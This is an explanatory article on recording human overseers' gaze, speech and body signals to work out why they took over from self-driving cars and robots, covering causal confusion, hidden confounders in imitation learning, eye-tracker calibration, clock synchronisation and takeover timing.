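# Recording what human overseers look at and say, to find out why they intervened

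## What an intervention record leaves out

Many learning systems work under a person who can stop them. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, and an operator watches a robot arm through a camera feed, ready to take the controls. This person is the overseer, and the system is the learner. An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops, corrects or takes over from the learner. In a vehicle, it is also called a takeover. An intervention prevents immediate trouble, and engineers later use it to train the learner to handle the same situation better.

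That training depends on knowing what the overseer reacted to, which the log usually doesn't show. Researchers have tried to recover this information by recording the overseer as well as the machine, with eye trackers, microphones, questionnaires, and sensors on the scalp and skin.

An ordinary log holds what the machine sensed and did, what the person did, and which of the two had control. This is enough to find patterns across many interventions. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and stepped in when they saw fit. They tended to do so when the robot's progress stalled. Their corrections were noisy. By a reference measure of long-run value, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. Such a log cannot show why a person stepped in on a particular occasion. *MILE* (2025), a method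 for learning from interventions, models the operator as taking over when they predict that the robot may fail. A prediction is harder to reconstruct than a reaction, because a timely intervention prevents the failure that would have explained it.

### An example with 200 takeovers

In an invented example, a test vehicle's only sensor is a forward-facing camera, and its safety driver takes control 200 times. The driver is reacting to something inside the camera's view in 150 of these cases, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and to something outside it in the other 50, such as a cyclist drawing level with the rear door or an ambulance coming up behind. The log lists all 200 takeovers but has no field that separates the two groups.

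Let O be the learner's observations, here the camera image, and let U be whatever the overseer can perceive and the learner cannot. The overseer perceives X = (O, U). Let Z be the intervention, equal to 1 when the driver takes over and 0 otherwise. Z depends on X, so it may depend on O, U or both.

The simplest way to train on such data is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. Given N pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the person took, the training procedure looks for the policy π with the smallest average error:

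L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the gap between the predicted action and the recorded one. If the action of interest is the takeover, this amounts to fitting P(Z | O), the probability of a takeover given the image. U appears nowhere in the fit, but it still has an effect on it:

P(Z | O) = Σᵤ P(Z | O, U = u) · P(U = u | O)

The learner averages over everything that might have been happening out of view, weighted by how often each possibility occurred with that image in the training data. Suppose the driver takes over whenever a cyclist draws level, and this happens on 10 of every 100 passes along streets with a bus lane and 1 of every 100 passes elsewhere. The camera records the bus-lane markings but never the cyclist. A learner that fits these data perfectly will put the probability of a takeover at 0.10 where there are markings and 0.01 where there are none. Both predictions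 are correct, but the learner bases them on the markings, although the cyclist caused the takeovers. The learner would also be useless for detecting cyclists, because a car that brakes only when the probability exceeds 0.5 would never brake.

The figures hold only as long as cyclists keep to the same streets. In a city that bans them from bus lanes, the car would be cautious in the wrong places. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that if the reward depends on the hidden context and the distribution of that context shifts between the expert's data and deployment, demonstrations alone no longer determine the right policy.

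Other ways of using the log have the same problem. *MILE* mentions an earlier method that gives a negative reward to states where a person intervened and zero to all others. In the example of the invented car, this method could give a negative reward to 50 images of clear road.

### Causal confusion and hidden cues

A learner can also pick up the wrong reason when the right one is visible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but on the road only the one with the masked image drives well. The other has learnt to brake when the brake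 light is on, because the light, though an effect of braking, predicts braking very well in the recordings. Once the network is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in front of it.

This is causal confusion: the true cause is in O, but the learner relies on a spurious cue that is also in O. Oddly, more information makes the learner worse, and held-out prediction error, the usual check on a trained model, does not reveal the fault. De Haan and colleagues tested for it by adding the previous action to the learner's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. The policies then either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite driving results by Wang and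 colleagues from a video-game simulator. A network that saw its own past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30, though with wide, overlapping spreads).

In the invented car, the equivalent might be a "manual control" lamp that the camera records as a reflection in the windscreen. If the training images run even slightly past the intervention onset (the driver's first physical input), the reflection could predict all 200 takeovers.

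Newer models still have the problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls it an open challenge in end-to-end driving and notes that a model can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its route. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that some robot policies that take spoken or written instructions exploit the viewpoint or the background instead of the instruction. It also offers a training method that often removes the shortcut, which is possible because the model's input already contains everything it needs.

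A policy can copy a person's recorded behaviour exactly and still perform badly if the person was responding to a cue missing from the record. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones filming motorway traffic from above. The footage gives each car's speed and position, but the drivers were also watching the tail lights of the car ahead, which the footage doesn't show. In a toy version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the human driver gets the full reward of 1 every time. A policy that exactly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour, given what the drone recorded, gets 0.5 on average, the same as tossing a coin.

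A cue that the sensors miss does less harm the more O reveals about it by some other route. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns and a learner that has no microphone. If the learner can see in front, behind and to the side, it can work out from the other cars' positions when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver. Without the side cameras, its reward drops to 0.5 whatever policy it follows.

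Zhang and colleagues turn this into a formal test. Behaviour cloning is sound if the learner has every input that the expert's decision used and nothing unobserved influences both the decision and its surroundings. If some inputs are missing, the test uses a causal diagram of the situation. Going by the diagram alone, the learner can match the expert if and only if some set of observed variables blocks every path between action and outcome, apart from those that run through the action's own effects. In the motorway example, the tail light influences both the driver's action and how well that action turns out, and no observed variable blocks that path. Numerical detail in the data can sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone rules it out.

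The literature often uses "confounding" for both failures. In *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), confounding variables are misleading features of the scene that the learner can see, such as the brake light, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the term for things the learner cannot see. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) lists causal confusion, sensor-shift, unobserved confounders and temporally correlated noise as terms in use, and *Shaking the foundations* (2021) adds "delusions" for cases where a model takes its own actions as evidence about its task. The symbols also conflict between papers. De Haan and colleagues, for example, write X for the learner's observations and Z for the confounder.

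Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, also distinguish hidden influences that the expert knows about from those the expert does not. In their airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal demand that the dataset omits, but when they set their margin they don't know about swings in operating costs that also affect the final price. Only the demand corresponds to U. Recording what a person looks at or says cannot reveal an influence that the person never noticed.

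A practical way to tell causal confusion from a hidden cue is to show a careful stranger the learner's recording and ask why the driver took over. If the stranger can find the answer in the images, the cause was in O. The distinction determines which remedies can work. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its input features (n features give 2ⁿ subsets), then find the right subset through trial runs or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. This recovered the true causes in their two control tasks, but in the Atari games only the trial runs worked. Neither method can find a correct subset in the case of the cyclist beside the rear door, because the cyclist is not in O.

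### What a recorded signal must add

A signal recorded from the overseer could be a gaze track, a spoken remark or a pulse. The information it must contain to explain an intervention depends on where the cause lies.

When the cue is hidden, R must add information about U beyond what O and Z give, so P(U | O, Z, R) must differ from P(U | O, Z). A glance at the left mirror just before a takeover adds such information because it makes it more likely that the cue was something behind or to the left. A racing pulse that occurs equally in all 200 takeovers adds none, however reliably it is measured.

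U plays no part in causal confusion, and R must show which part of O mattered. If the overseer looks at the pedestrian and never at the reflected lamp, the pedestrian is the more likely cause of the intervention. Training on gaze therefore relies on the assumption that overseers do not look at spurious cues.

With causal confusion, the learner already receives the feature it should be using, so better knowledge of the cause can directly improve the learner. This doesn't hold when the cue is hidden from the learner. Suppose R were perfect, and the driver had said "cyclist, left" at every takeover a cyclist prompted. On its next drive the car would still have one forward camera. It couldn't distinguish passes with a cyclist alongside from passes without one, and its best estimate on a street with a bus lane would still be 0.10. Shao and colleagues state this limit in general terms. The closest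 a learner can come to the expert, in squared error, is the average of what the expert would do over all the values of U that the learner's own history leaves open. That history can narrow the range, for instance if the car overtook the cyclist half a minute earlier. R recorded during training can't narrow it unless someone also feeds R to the learner live, which is possible only while an overseer is aboard.

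So for the 50 takeovers, R is mainly useful to the engineers, who can use it to decide where to mount a second camera, or which takeovers to keep out of the training set until that camera is installed.

In one experiment, a trained robot chose the correct arm reliably only when the cue was in O. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes a task in which operators had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, starting with the block outside the robot's field of view. When the operators stood in the room and could see the block, the trained robot chose the correct arm in 50 per cent of 30 trials, which is chance. When they saw only what the robot saw but already knew where the block was, it chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. When they first made the robot lean over and look, so that the block was in the recorded images before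 the choice of arm, it chose correctly 100 per cent of the time. Success at the whole pick-and-place task rose less, from 33 and 40 per cent in the first two conditions to 60 per cent. In the second condition, U was the operators' memory of where the block was, which no comparison of camera angles would have found.

Other teams have instead restricted the demonstrator to the learner's view. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) let their operator see only the live stream from the robot's onboard camera. Each policy they evaluated did substantially better when trained on these demonstrations than when trained on those of an operator who could see the whole workspace. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited a rule-based expert program in a driving simulator to what the learner's sensors could pick up,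 and the learner's score on one benchmark rose from 22.51 to 34.05. Some of that gain came from also making the expert more cautious where the learner would be unsure. On a second benchmark, the score rose only from 83.56 to 84.94.

These results are good evidence that hidden cues spoil training data, but removing those cues from the overseer's view would weaken supervision. A safety driver who could see only the forward camera feed would produce a cleaner log, but would have missed the cyclist and the ambulance. An overseer who is there to catch what the machine misses needs to see U, and recording R is the way to find out when U mattered.

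Different candidate signals show that the overseer reacted, when they reacted, where the cause of the intervention was, and why that cause called for action.

| Signal | What it records | When | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention log | Machine states, actions, who had control | Throughout | That, when |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest and for how long | Before and during the intervention | Where, when |
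| Attention map | Image regions near the gaze, or regions a person marks | Built afterwards | Where |
| Concurrent think-aloud | What the overseer says while supervising | During supervision | Why, roughly when |
| Spoken or written correction | What the learner should do differently | At the intervention or soon after | Why, in part |
| Reasons given afterwards | The overseer's own account | After the run | Why |
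| Cause label | A category assigned to the logged event | Afterwards, often by someone else | Why, coarsely |
| Brain signals | Responses such as the error-related potential, which follows the perception of an error | Just after the perception | That, when |
| Body signals | Pulse, sweating, muscle tension | Around the intervention | That, roughly when |

No single row settles the cause of a takeover, though several together can shift the odds that it belongs to the 50 or to the 150. Gaze comes closest to indicating the cause, but only in one direction. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a feature people look at is probably important, but people also attend to things without looking at them and act on what they remember, so a feature they don't look at may be important too.

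Some causes of intervention are not visible. After each run, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) asked people who had supervised a mobile robot why they stepped in. Many named something visible, such as a wall or a dead end. One followed a timing rule, giving the robot a while to recover before taking over. An eye tracker would have recorded that person watching a robot in difficulty, but the elapsed time that prompted the intervention would not have appeared in the image.

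## Recording gaze in the seconds before a takeover

An eye tracker estimates the direction of a person's gaze many times a second, usually from images of the eyes. To link gaze to a takeover, a research team chooses and calibrates a tracker, synchronizes its data with the car's log, and finds the intervention onset. The team then converts the raw signal into glances at particular parts of the scene and compares them with the same driver's glances when nothing was wrong. A mistake at any step can assign a glance to the wrong object or place it on the wrong side of the onset.

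### Choosing and calibrating a tracker

Head-mounted trackers are glasses with cameras that film the wearer's eyes and another camera that films the view ahead. They turn with the head, so they keep working when a driver looks over a shoulder. But they record gaze as points in the glasses' video, and the learner's camera doesn't turn with the head, so somebody has to map each point onto the learner's image.

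Remote trackers sit on the dashboard or windscreen, and the driver wears no equipment, which makes long recordings practical. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, used remote trackers in ten Volvos and analysed about 163 hours of driving by 17 people. They classified a glance as on the path if it fell inside an ellipse 20 degrees wide and 14 degrees high, and as off the path otherwise. These two categories are enough to measure how often drivers look away, but they don't distinguish a look at the left mirror from a look at a phone.

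An overseer who works at a desk, such as a remote robot operator, can use a screen-based tracker, which sits under the monitor and records where on the display they are looking.

Many studies of everyday driving film the driver's face instead of using an eye tracker, and human coders classify each frame. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, coded 30 frames a second. Their categories were the road, the instrument cluster, the centre console or lap, the mirrors, and other. The mirrors category also included the windows on both sides of the car, so it could not distinguish a glance at the cyclist from a glance at the ambulance in the example of the 200 takeovers.

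To calibrate an eye tracker, the driver looks at points in known positions, and software fits a model that estimates gaze direction from the appearance of the eyes. An error of one degree shifts the estimated gaze by 35 centimetres on an object 20 metres away. That is accurate enough to show that the driver looked at a car, but not which of two pedestrians standing side by side they looked at. For takeovers, the calibration points should include the mirrors and side windows, because a model that is accurate for the road ahead may be inaccurate at large angles.

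### Putting the recordings on one clock

The eye tracker, the car and the cameras each have their own clock. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) put eye-tracking glasses on 14 people who rode in a self-driving car on a test track. They calculated the time of each frame of the glasses' video from the video's start time and frame rate, then matched the frames to the car's data. This works as long as the frame rate is exact. A clock that runs fast by one part in 10,000 is wrong by 0.36 seconds after an hour. In *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, Shabani and Farhani (2026) therefore estimated both a constant offset between the clocks and a steady drift for each recording.

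Errors of this kind can remain in widely used data for years. DR(eye)VE is a public dataset of six hours of real driving, in which eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a second camera filmed from the roof of the car. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) re-examined it in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* and found that the two videos were out of step by seven frames on average, or about a quarter of a second, and by more than a second in a tenth of the videos. In one example, a car is on the left in the driver's view but on the right in the roof camera's view at what should be the same moment. The videos had no timestamps, so they realigned them by hand, using events that both cameras had filmed, such as a sweep of the wipers or a change of traffic lights.

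At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres in a second. If the gaze recording and the video are out of sync by that second, a look at a pedestrian can be matched to a parked van that has taken the pedestrian's place in the image.

### Dating the intervention onset

A car's log usually gives the moment when the automation switched off. By then the driver has often started to act. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, measured the difference in ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the switch to ten seconds after it and combines video of the road with pedal, steering and system data. Wang and Zhou took the first input to be the start of the first brake or steering action, and counted steering only if the wheel turned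 faster than two degrees a second. The lead time is then

L = T(switch-off) − T(first input)

and it is positive if the driver acted while the automation was still on. Wang and Zhou calculated it for a subset of 6,206 takeovers that they had reviewed by hand. Among those that involved braking or steering, L was positive in 65.6 per cent.

The median lead was 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the dataset's video, so for a typical takeover it makes little difference which of the two moments an analyst uses. It matters more in the minority of cases with a long gap. Wang and Zhou also looked at 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing on the one ahead. In 54 of them, the only input came more than two seconds before the switch. Some of those early inputs may have been unrelated to the takeover. For those that were part of it, a window that ended at the switch would include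 more than two seconds of glances from after the driver had begun to intervene.

Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of their definition because pressing it overrides some systems and switches others off. A driver who cancels with a button or stalk may leave no trace in the pedal or steering data. To explain takeovers, an analyst needs the time of the first physical input of any kind, including a button press. Otherwise the analyst would date a cancellation from when the driver next braked, which is too late.

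Glances made after a takeover begins may be effects of it. Gershon and colleagues observed drivers' gaze when a hands-free system in a Cadillac asked them to take over. For the first 0.3 seconds, drivers looked at the road about as much as before, and then their glances shifted towards the instrument cluster. A driver who looks at the dashboard half a second after braking is probably checking whether the automation is off. An analyst who treated that glance as the reason for braking would be mistaking an effect for a cause, as did the network that learnt to brake when the brake light was on.

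If a driver looks at the hazard after taking over, that look is also hard to interpret, because the danger often grows after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these takeovers, the time to collision fell to a lower value in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. These drivers had to watch the car ahead whatever prompted the takeover.

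The driver's first input also comes after they notice the problem, since they need time to recognise it and move a hand or foot. Kotseruba and Tsotsos allowed about one second between gaze and action in their annotations of DR(eye)VE. The period searched for the cue should therefore start at least a second or two before the first input and end at that input.

### Turning raw gaze into glances

People see very little during a saccade or a blink, so analysts normally keep only the fixations. The original DR(eye)VE gaze maps also included saccades and blinks, and pooled the data over one second. A quick look down at the speedometer therefore left a vertical trail of points across the image of the road. Nearly 3 per cent of fixations were on the speedometer, the mirrors or passengers, but the maps also placed these on the road.

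After Kotseruba and Tsotsos corrected these and other errors, every gaze-prediction model they tested matched the data better on three of four measures. All of the models did worse on the fourth, which rewards high values exactly at the points where people looked. The corrected maps are smoother than the originals, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing errors.

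Remote trackers in moving cars often can't separate individual fixations, so researchers work with glances instead. A glance begins when the eyes move to an area and lasts until they move to another, however many fixations it contains. Morando and colleagues cleaned the signal from the Volvos with six rules:

- They discarded glances cut off by the start or end of a segment.
- If the signal dropped out between two glances and the moment of transition was unknown, they discarded both.
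- They filled gaps shorter than 0.3 seconds when the eyes were in the same area before and after.
- They overwrote glances shorter than 0.15 seconds, because a fixation takes at least that long.
- If the signal was missing for less than 0.1 seconds during a move from one area to another, they added the gap to the next glance.
- They overwrote off-path glances shorter than 0.3 seconds as probable blinks.

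The cleaned data for manual driving agreed well with glances that human coders had labelled in two large American studies. But Morando and colleagues wrote the rules for steady driving on straight roads, and excluded hard braking, collision warnings, and any stretch in which the driver overrode the cruise control. If an analyst cuts the recording at the onset of the takeover and then cleans it, the first rule deletes the glance in progress at the cut, which is the one most likely to contain the cue. Cleaning the whole drive before cutting it avoids this. The blink rule can also erase a very quick look at a mirror, so someone should check the last few seconds against video of the driver's face.

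Next, the analyst assigns each glance to an area of the scene. In the learner's camera image, an area can be an object, such as a pedestrian or the car ahead. To explain takeovers, the areas must also include each side window, each mirror, the view over each shoulder, and the dashboard, which the camera doesn't show. A fixation on the left mirror counts as looking at the road behind.

The original DR(eye)VE maps handled looks outside the camera's view badly. Some ended up at random places in the scene. For others, the dataset's creators removed the gaze data and left a blank map without marking the removal. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found such looks in virtually all the safety-critical situations, such as crossing an intersection. They moved each one to the edge of the image, keeping its direction and height. This is reasonable for gaze masks, which have to fit inside the image. For explaining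 a takeover, a separate label such as "outside, left" is better, because a point on the left edge could also mean that the driver looked at something visible there.

### Comparing with ordinary glances

Drivers often look to the side, so a side glance before a takeover is evidence of why they took over only if such glances are less common when nothing is wrong. The glances used for comparison should come from the same driver in similar conditions. Morando and colleagues found that glances depended on whether the assistance was on, whether a car was close ahead, and whether it was light or dark.

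Wang and Zhou compared takeovers with stretches in which the automation stayed on, and the same design could be used to study glances. They drew each comparison stretch from the same drive, aimed for a similar starting speed, and required no disengagement within a minute. Good matches can be scarce, and Wang and Zhou had to relax the speed condition for 37.4 per cent of the comparison stretches.

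The baseline should also be recent. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 drivers through their first month of using Tesla's Autopilot. They spent more time glancing off the road as the weeks passed, so a baseline from the first week would make ordinary glances in the fourth week look unusual.

Planned manoeuvres need their own comparison group. Wang and Zhou count 9,863 of the 16,446 ADAS-TO clips (60 per cent) as turns, lane changes, or stops for lights or signs. Drivers should look in the mirror before changing lanes anyway, so that look does not show whether the automation was at fault.

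The example of the 200 takeovers shows how much a side glance can contribute. A hidden cue prompted 50 of them, so before looking at any gaze data, the probability that a given takeover had a hidden cue is 25 per cent. Suppose that the driver looks to the side in the three seconds before onset in 40 of those 50 takeovers and in 30 of the other 150. By Bayes' rule:

P(hidden | side glance) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57

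Counting gives the same figure. Of the 70 takeovers with a side glance, 40 had a hidden cue. The glance is four times as common with a hidden cue as without one, but when it occurs there is still a 43 per cent chance that the cause was in the camera's view. Takeovers without a side glance are easier to classify, since only 10 of those 130, or 8 per cent, had a hidden cue. In those 10, the driver may have heard the ambulance or noticed the cyclist in peripheral vision.

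The result depends heavily on how often hidden cues cause takeovers. If they caused 5 per cent of takeovers instead of 25, the same side glance would raise the probability of a hidden cue to only 17 per cent.

The probability that a takeover with a side glance had a hidden cue also depends on the length of the window. Suppose that ordinary side glances come at a steady rate, enough to put at least one in 20 per cent of three-second windows. A ten-second window would then contain at least one in 52 per cent of cases. Side glances would appear before about 44 of the 50 hidden-cue takeovers and 79 of the other 150. The probability would fall from 57 to 36 per cent, because the longer window catches a few more true cues and many more unrelated glances.

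### When the tracker loses the eyes

A dashboard tracker has no clear view of the driver's eyes during a look over the shoulder, which is also when the driver is most likely to be looking at something outside the learner's camera image. To measure the problem, Shabani and Farhani recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours with two trackers at once, a remote one on the windscreen and a pair of glasses. The remote tracker lost the driver's head 8.5 per cent of the time, often during shoulder checks, mirror glances and looks along side roads. The glasses kept recording through these dropouts and so provided the true direction of gaze for comparison.

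Counting a dropout as no side glance would distort the calculation above. Suppose 20 of the 40 side glances before hidden-cue takeovers were over the shoulder, and the tracker lost all 20 but recorded all 30 mirror glances before the other takeovers. The share of takeovers with a hidden cue would then fall from 57 to 40 per cent among those with a recorded side glance, and rise from 8 to 20 per cent among those without one.

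Shabani and Farhani also trained a model to fill the gaps. It receives two seconds of gaze and head movement from before the dropout and video of the scene, and estimates gaze at each moment without using any later tracker data. They tested it on 2,047 dropouts, always from drivers whose recordings it had not trained on. For a typical driver, the median error was 10.5 degrees if the scene video kept running and 12.9 degrees if it froze at the start of the dropout. Repeating the last known gaze direction gave an error of 22.2 degrees. Methods that could also use data from after the gap still had errors of 14 to 16 degrees, because the head usually faces forwards both before and after a shoulder check.

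At 20 metres, an error of 10.5 degrees is 3.7 metres. This may be accurate enough to tell a look to the left from a look at the road ahead, but it is too coarse to tell a look at a cyclist from a look at the car behind. The better figure also depends on video from the glasses, which turned with the driver's head and so showed where the driver was facing. A car with only fixed cameras has no such video, and a driver wearing the glasses already has a working tracker. Shabani and Farhani therefore describe the two figures as an optimistic and a conservative case.

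The filled-in values are also limited as evidence about a takeover for a more basic reason. They predict where a driver would probably look, without any measurement of the eyes during the gap. With the frozen video, they depend only on the recording from before the dropout and on how long the dropout has lasted, so they add nothing to that recording about what the driver saw. It is safer to keep the dropout itself as an observation. If the head was turning left when the signal stopped, the driver probably looked left, and cabin video can confirm this.

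### What studies of drivers have measured

Researchers have recorded glances around hundreds of takeovers on real roads, mostly to find out whether automation makes drivers inattentive. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, studied drivers who switched off Tesla's Autopilot themselves. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses data from 290 such events on motorways, none of them critical, to model statistically how long glances last and where the eyes go next. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest were towards the lap and centre console, and 22 per cent of those lasted more than two seconds. According to a literature summary in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), these glances were on average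 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on, and the share lasting more than two seconds was 425 per cent higher.

CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) quotes the conclusion that drivers looked at the road less before disengaging Autopilot than afterwards. This is good evidence of inattention, but it doesn't show what made them take over. A driver might look up from the touchscreen, see a lorry drifting across the lane marking, and brake. The glance data would include a long look at the touchscreen and a short one at the road, but not the lorry.

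One finding from the Autopilot model does help explain takeovers. Drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, such as mirror checks, with Autopilot on than when driving manually. A side glance under automation should therefore be stronger evidence of a hidden cue than a baseline from manual driving would suggest. In the invented example, if side glances occurred in 15 of the 150 other takeovers instead of 30, and the 40 stayed the same, a side glance would raise the probability of a hidden cue to 73 per cent.

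Gershon and colleagues studied disengagements that the automation started. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with the hands-free system Super Cruise for a month. The system initiated 265 disengagements over 5,514 miles of driving with it on. The median share of glances at the road fell from 91 per cent before the takeover request to 69 per cent after it, while the share at the instrument cluster rose from 14 to 25 per cent. Drivers also switched their gaze between areas 43 per cent more often, and their glances began to return to the road after 6.1 seconds on average. Gershon and colleagues suggest that the drivers were looking for information about the disengagement or the state of the automation.

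The request prompted these takeovers, so there was no unknown cue to find. The same is true of the test-track experiment by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, in which an alarm sounded 30 seconds after the automation came on. The drivers had been using a phone or searching a bag for screws, and they took control on an otherwise empty track.

ADAS-TO has the opposite gap, with thousands of takeovers that drivers started themselves but no video of the driver. Its road video can still narrow down the causes. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found that in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead. In 97 of those, a car that was plainly visible in the video was missing from the vehicle's tracking data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. A learner that trains on the video therefore has the car ahead in its observations, but the same car may be a hidden cue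 for a learner that trains on the list of tracked vehicles.

None of these studies paired the driver's glances before a self-initiated takeover with an independent record of what prompted it, so we have no measured numbers to replace the invented 40 and 30. Experimenters could get them most directly by planting cues, so that they know what caused each takeover and can count how often a side glance came before it.

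### Overseers at a screen

The figures above all come from people in cars, but the same procedure applies to an overseer at a screen, and the geometry is simpler. If a robot operator's monitor shows exactly what the learner receives, every fixation on the monitor falls on some part of O, so nobody has to map one camera's view onto another's. A hidden cue must then have come from somewhere else, such as a sound, a second monitor, or the operator's memory of where a block was. Looks away from the screen correspond to a driver's side glances, and a tracker under the monitor can miss them just as a dashboard tracker misses a shoulder check.

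A remote driver may have separate screens for the front, side and rear views. If the learner trains only on the front view, a look at the rear screen is equivalent to a mirror glance, except that the tracker can also show which vehicle the driver looked at.

People who review a language model's answers, or the steps that a software agent proposes, mostly look at text, so the areas of the scene are lines, blocks of code and buttons. The recording has to include scrolling and the position of every window, because the same spot on the screen can hold different text a second later. Reviewers look at almost every line as they read, so a fixation on the faulty line is weak evidence that they noticed the fault. Going back to the line, or spending much longer on it than on other lines of the same length, is stronger evidence if the reviewer rarely does either with text they accept.

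It is also harder to tell when a reviewer first noticed a problem than when a driver did. A driver who sees a hazard brakes within seconds, but a reviewer may spot an error in the second paragraph, read to the end, and only then click "reject". A gaze recording of the last three seconds before the click might show the reviewer looking only at the button.

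## What an eye tracker cannot show

To explain a takeover, an analyst has to infer what the driver noticed from where the driver looked. This inference can be wrong, because the driver may have reacted to something without looking at it, or looked at something without taking it in. The driver may also have reacted to something heard or felt, such as a siren or a jolt.

### Attending without looking

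People can attend to something without turning their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which the psychologist Michael Posner and his collaborators demonstrated this. Participants kept their eyes on a point between two boxes. A signal drew their attention to one box, and then a target appeared in one of the two. Compared with trials that had no signal, they responded about 25 milliseconds faster when the target appeared in the signalled box, and slower by a similar amount when it appeared in the other. An eye tracker would have recorded the same gaze in both cases.

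Wolfe and colleagues then tested whether such signals matter on the road. They showed 100 people dashcam clips of near-collisions and asked them to press a key to indicate which side the hazard was on. In some clips, a red ring expanded around the hazard just as it began to develop. In others, the ring expanded around a harmless object. A ring on the hazard made people respond faster, and a ring in the wrong place made them miss more hazards. People took part online and were free to move their eyes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from covert attention.

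People also shift their attention to the target of a saccade before their eyes move, as Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) explain in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a review of 60 papers on driving, walking and flying. They add that drivers sometimes respond to a hazard before they look at it. If a driver brakes before looking, the relevant glance comes after the intervention onset, and an analyst can't easily distinguish it from a glance that the takeover caused.

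### What drivers see without looking

*Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* describes the normal visual field as about 160 degrees wide. If the camera in the invented test car covers 60 degrees, a driver looking straight ahead sees another 50 degrees on each side that the camera misses. A cyclist level with the rear door is too far back to be in the driver's visual field, but the mirror that shows the cyclist is within it. Vater and colleagues describe a study in which drivers timed their response to an overtaking motorcycle by using the side mirror without looking directly at it.

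According to *Measuring Driver Perception*, visual acuity is highest within 2 degrees of the point of gaze, and people can commonly recognise objects up to 5 degrees away. Between 5 and 10 degrees, sharpness and colour sensitivity decline steadily. At a distance of 20 metres, 5 degrees spans 1.75 metres, so a driver looking at the car ahead may well recognise a pedestrian standing beside it. Farther out, the main difficulty is crowding, which makes objects close to one another hard to identify even when each would be large enough to make out alone.

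Peripheral vision is therefore better at detecting that something has changed, and where, than at identifying it. Vater and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which a stop sign turned into a yield sign. Drivers could notice the change out of the corner of the eye, but they had to look at the sign to identify it. A driver may likewise take over because something moved on the left, before knowing what it was.

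In *Out of the corner of the driver's eye*, Huestegge and Böckler (2016) reanalysed the eye movements of 40 drivers who had each looked at 89 photographs of traffic, for two seconds per photograph. The drivers pressed a key whenever a scene called for braking or slowing down. Driving instructors had already sorted the scenes by how strongly they called for braking. When drivers pressed the key, they had looked at the hazard in 96.2 per cent of cases if it was high-level and 40.3 per cent if it was medium-level.

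Some of those responses may have had nothing to do with the hazard. Drivers also pressed the key in 15.1 per cent of the scenes with no clear hazard, compared with 45.4 per cent of the medium-level scenes. If drivers responded to irrelevant things equally often in both kinds of scene, a third of the medium-level responses were not about the hazard. Even if drivers made all of those responses without looking at the hazard, they also made about 40 per cent of the remaining responses without looking at it.

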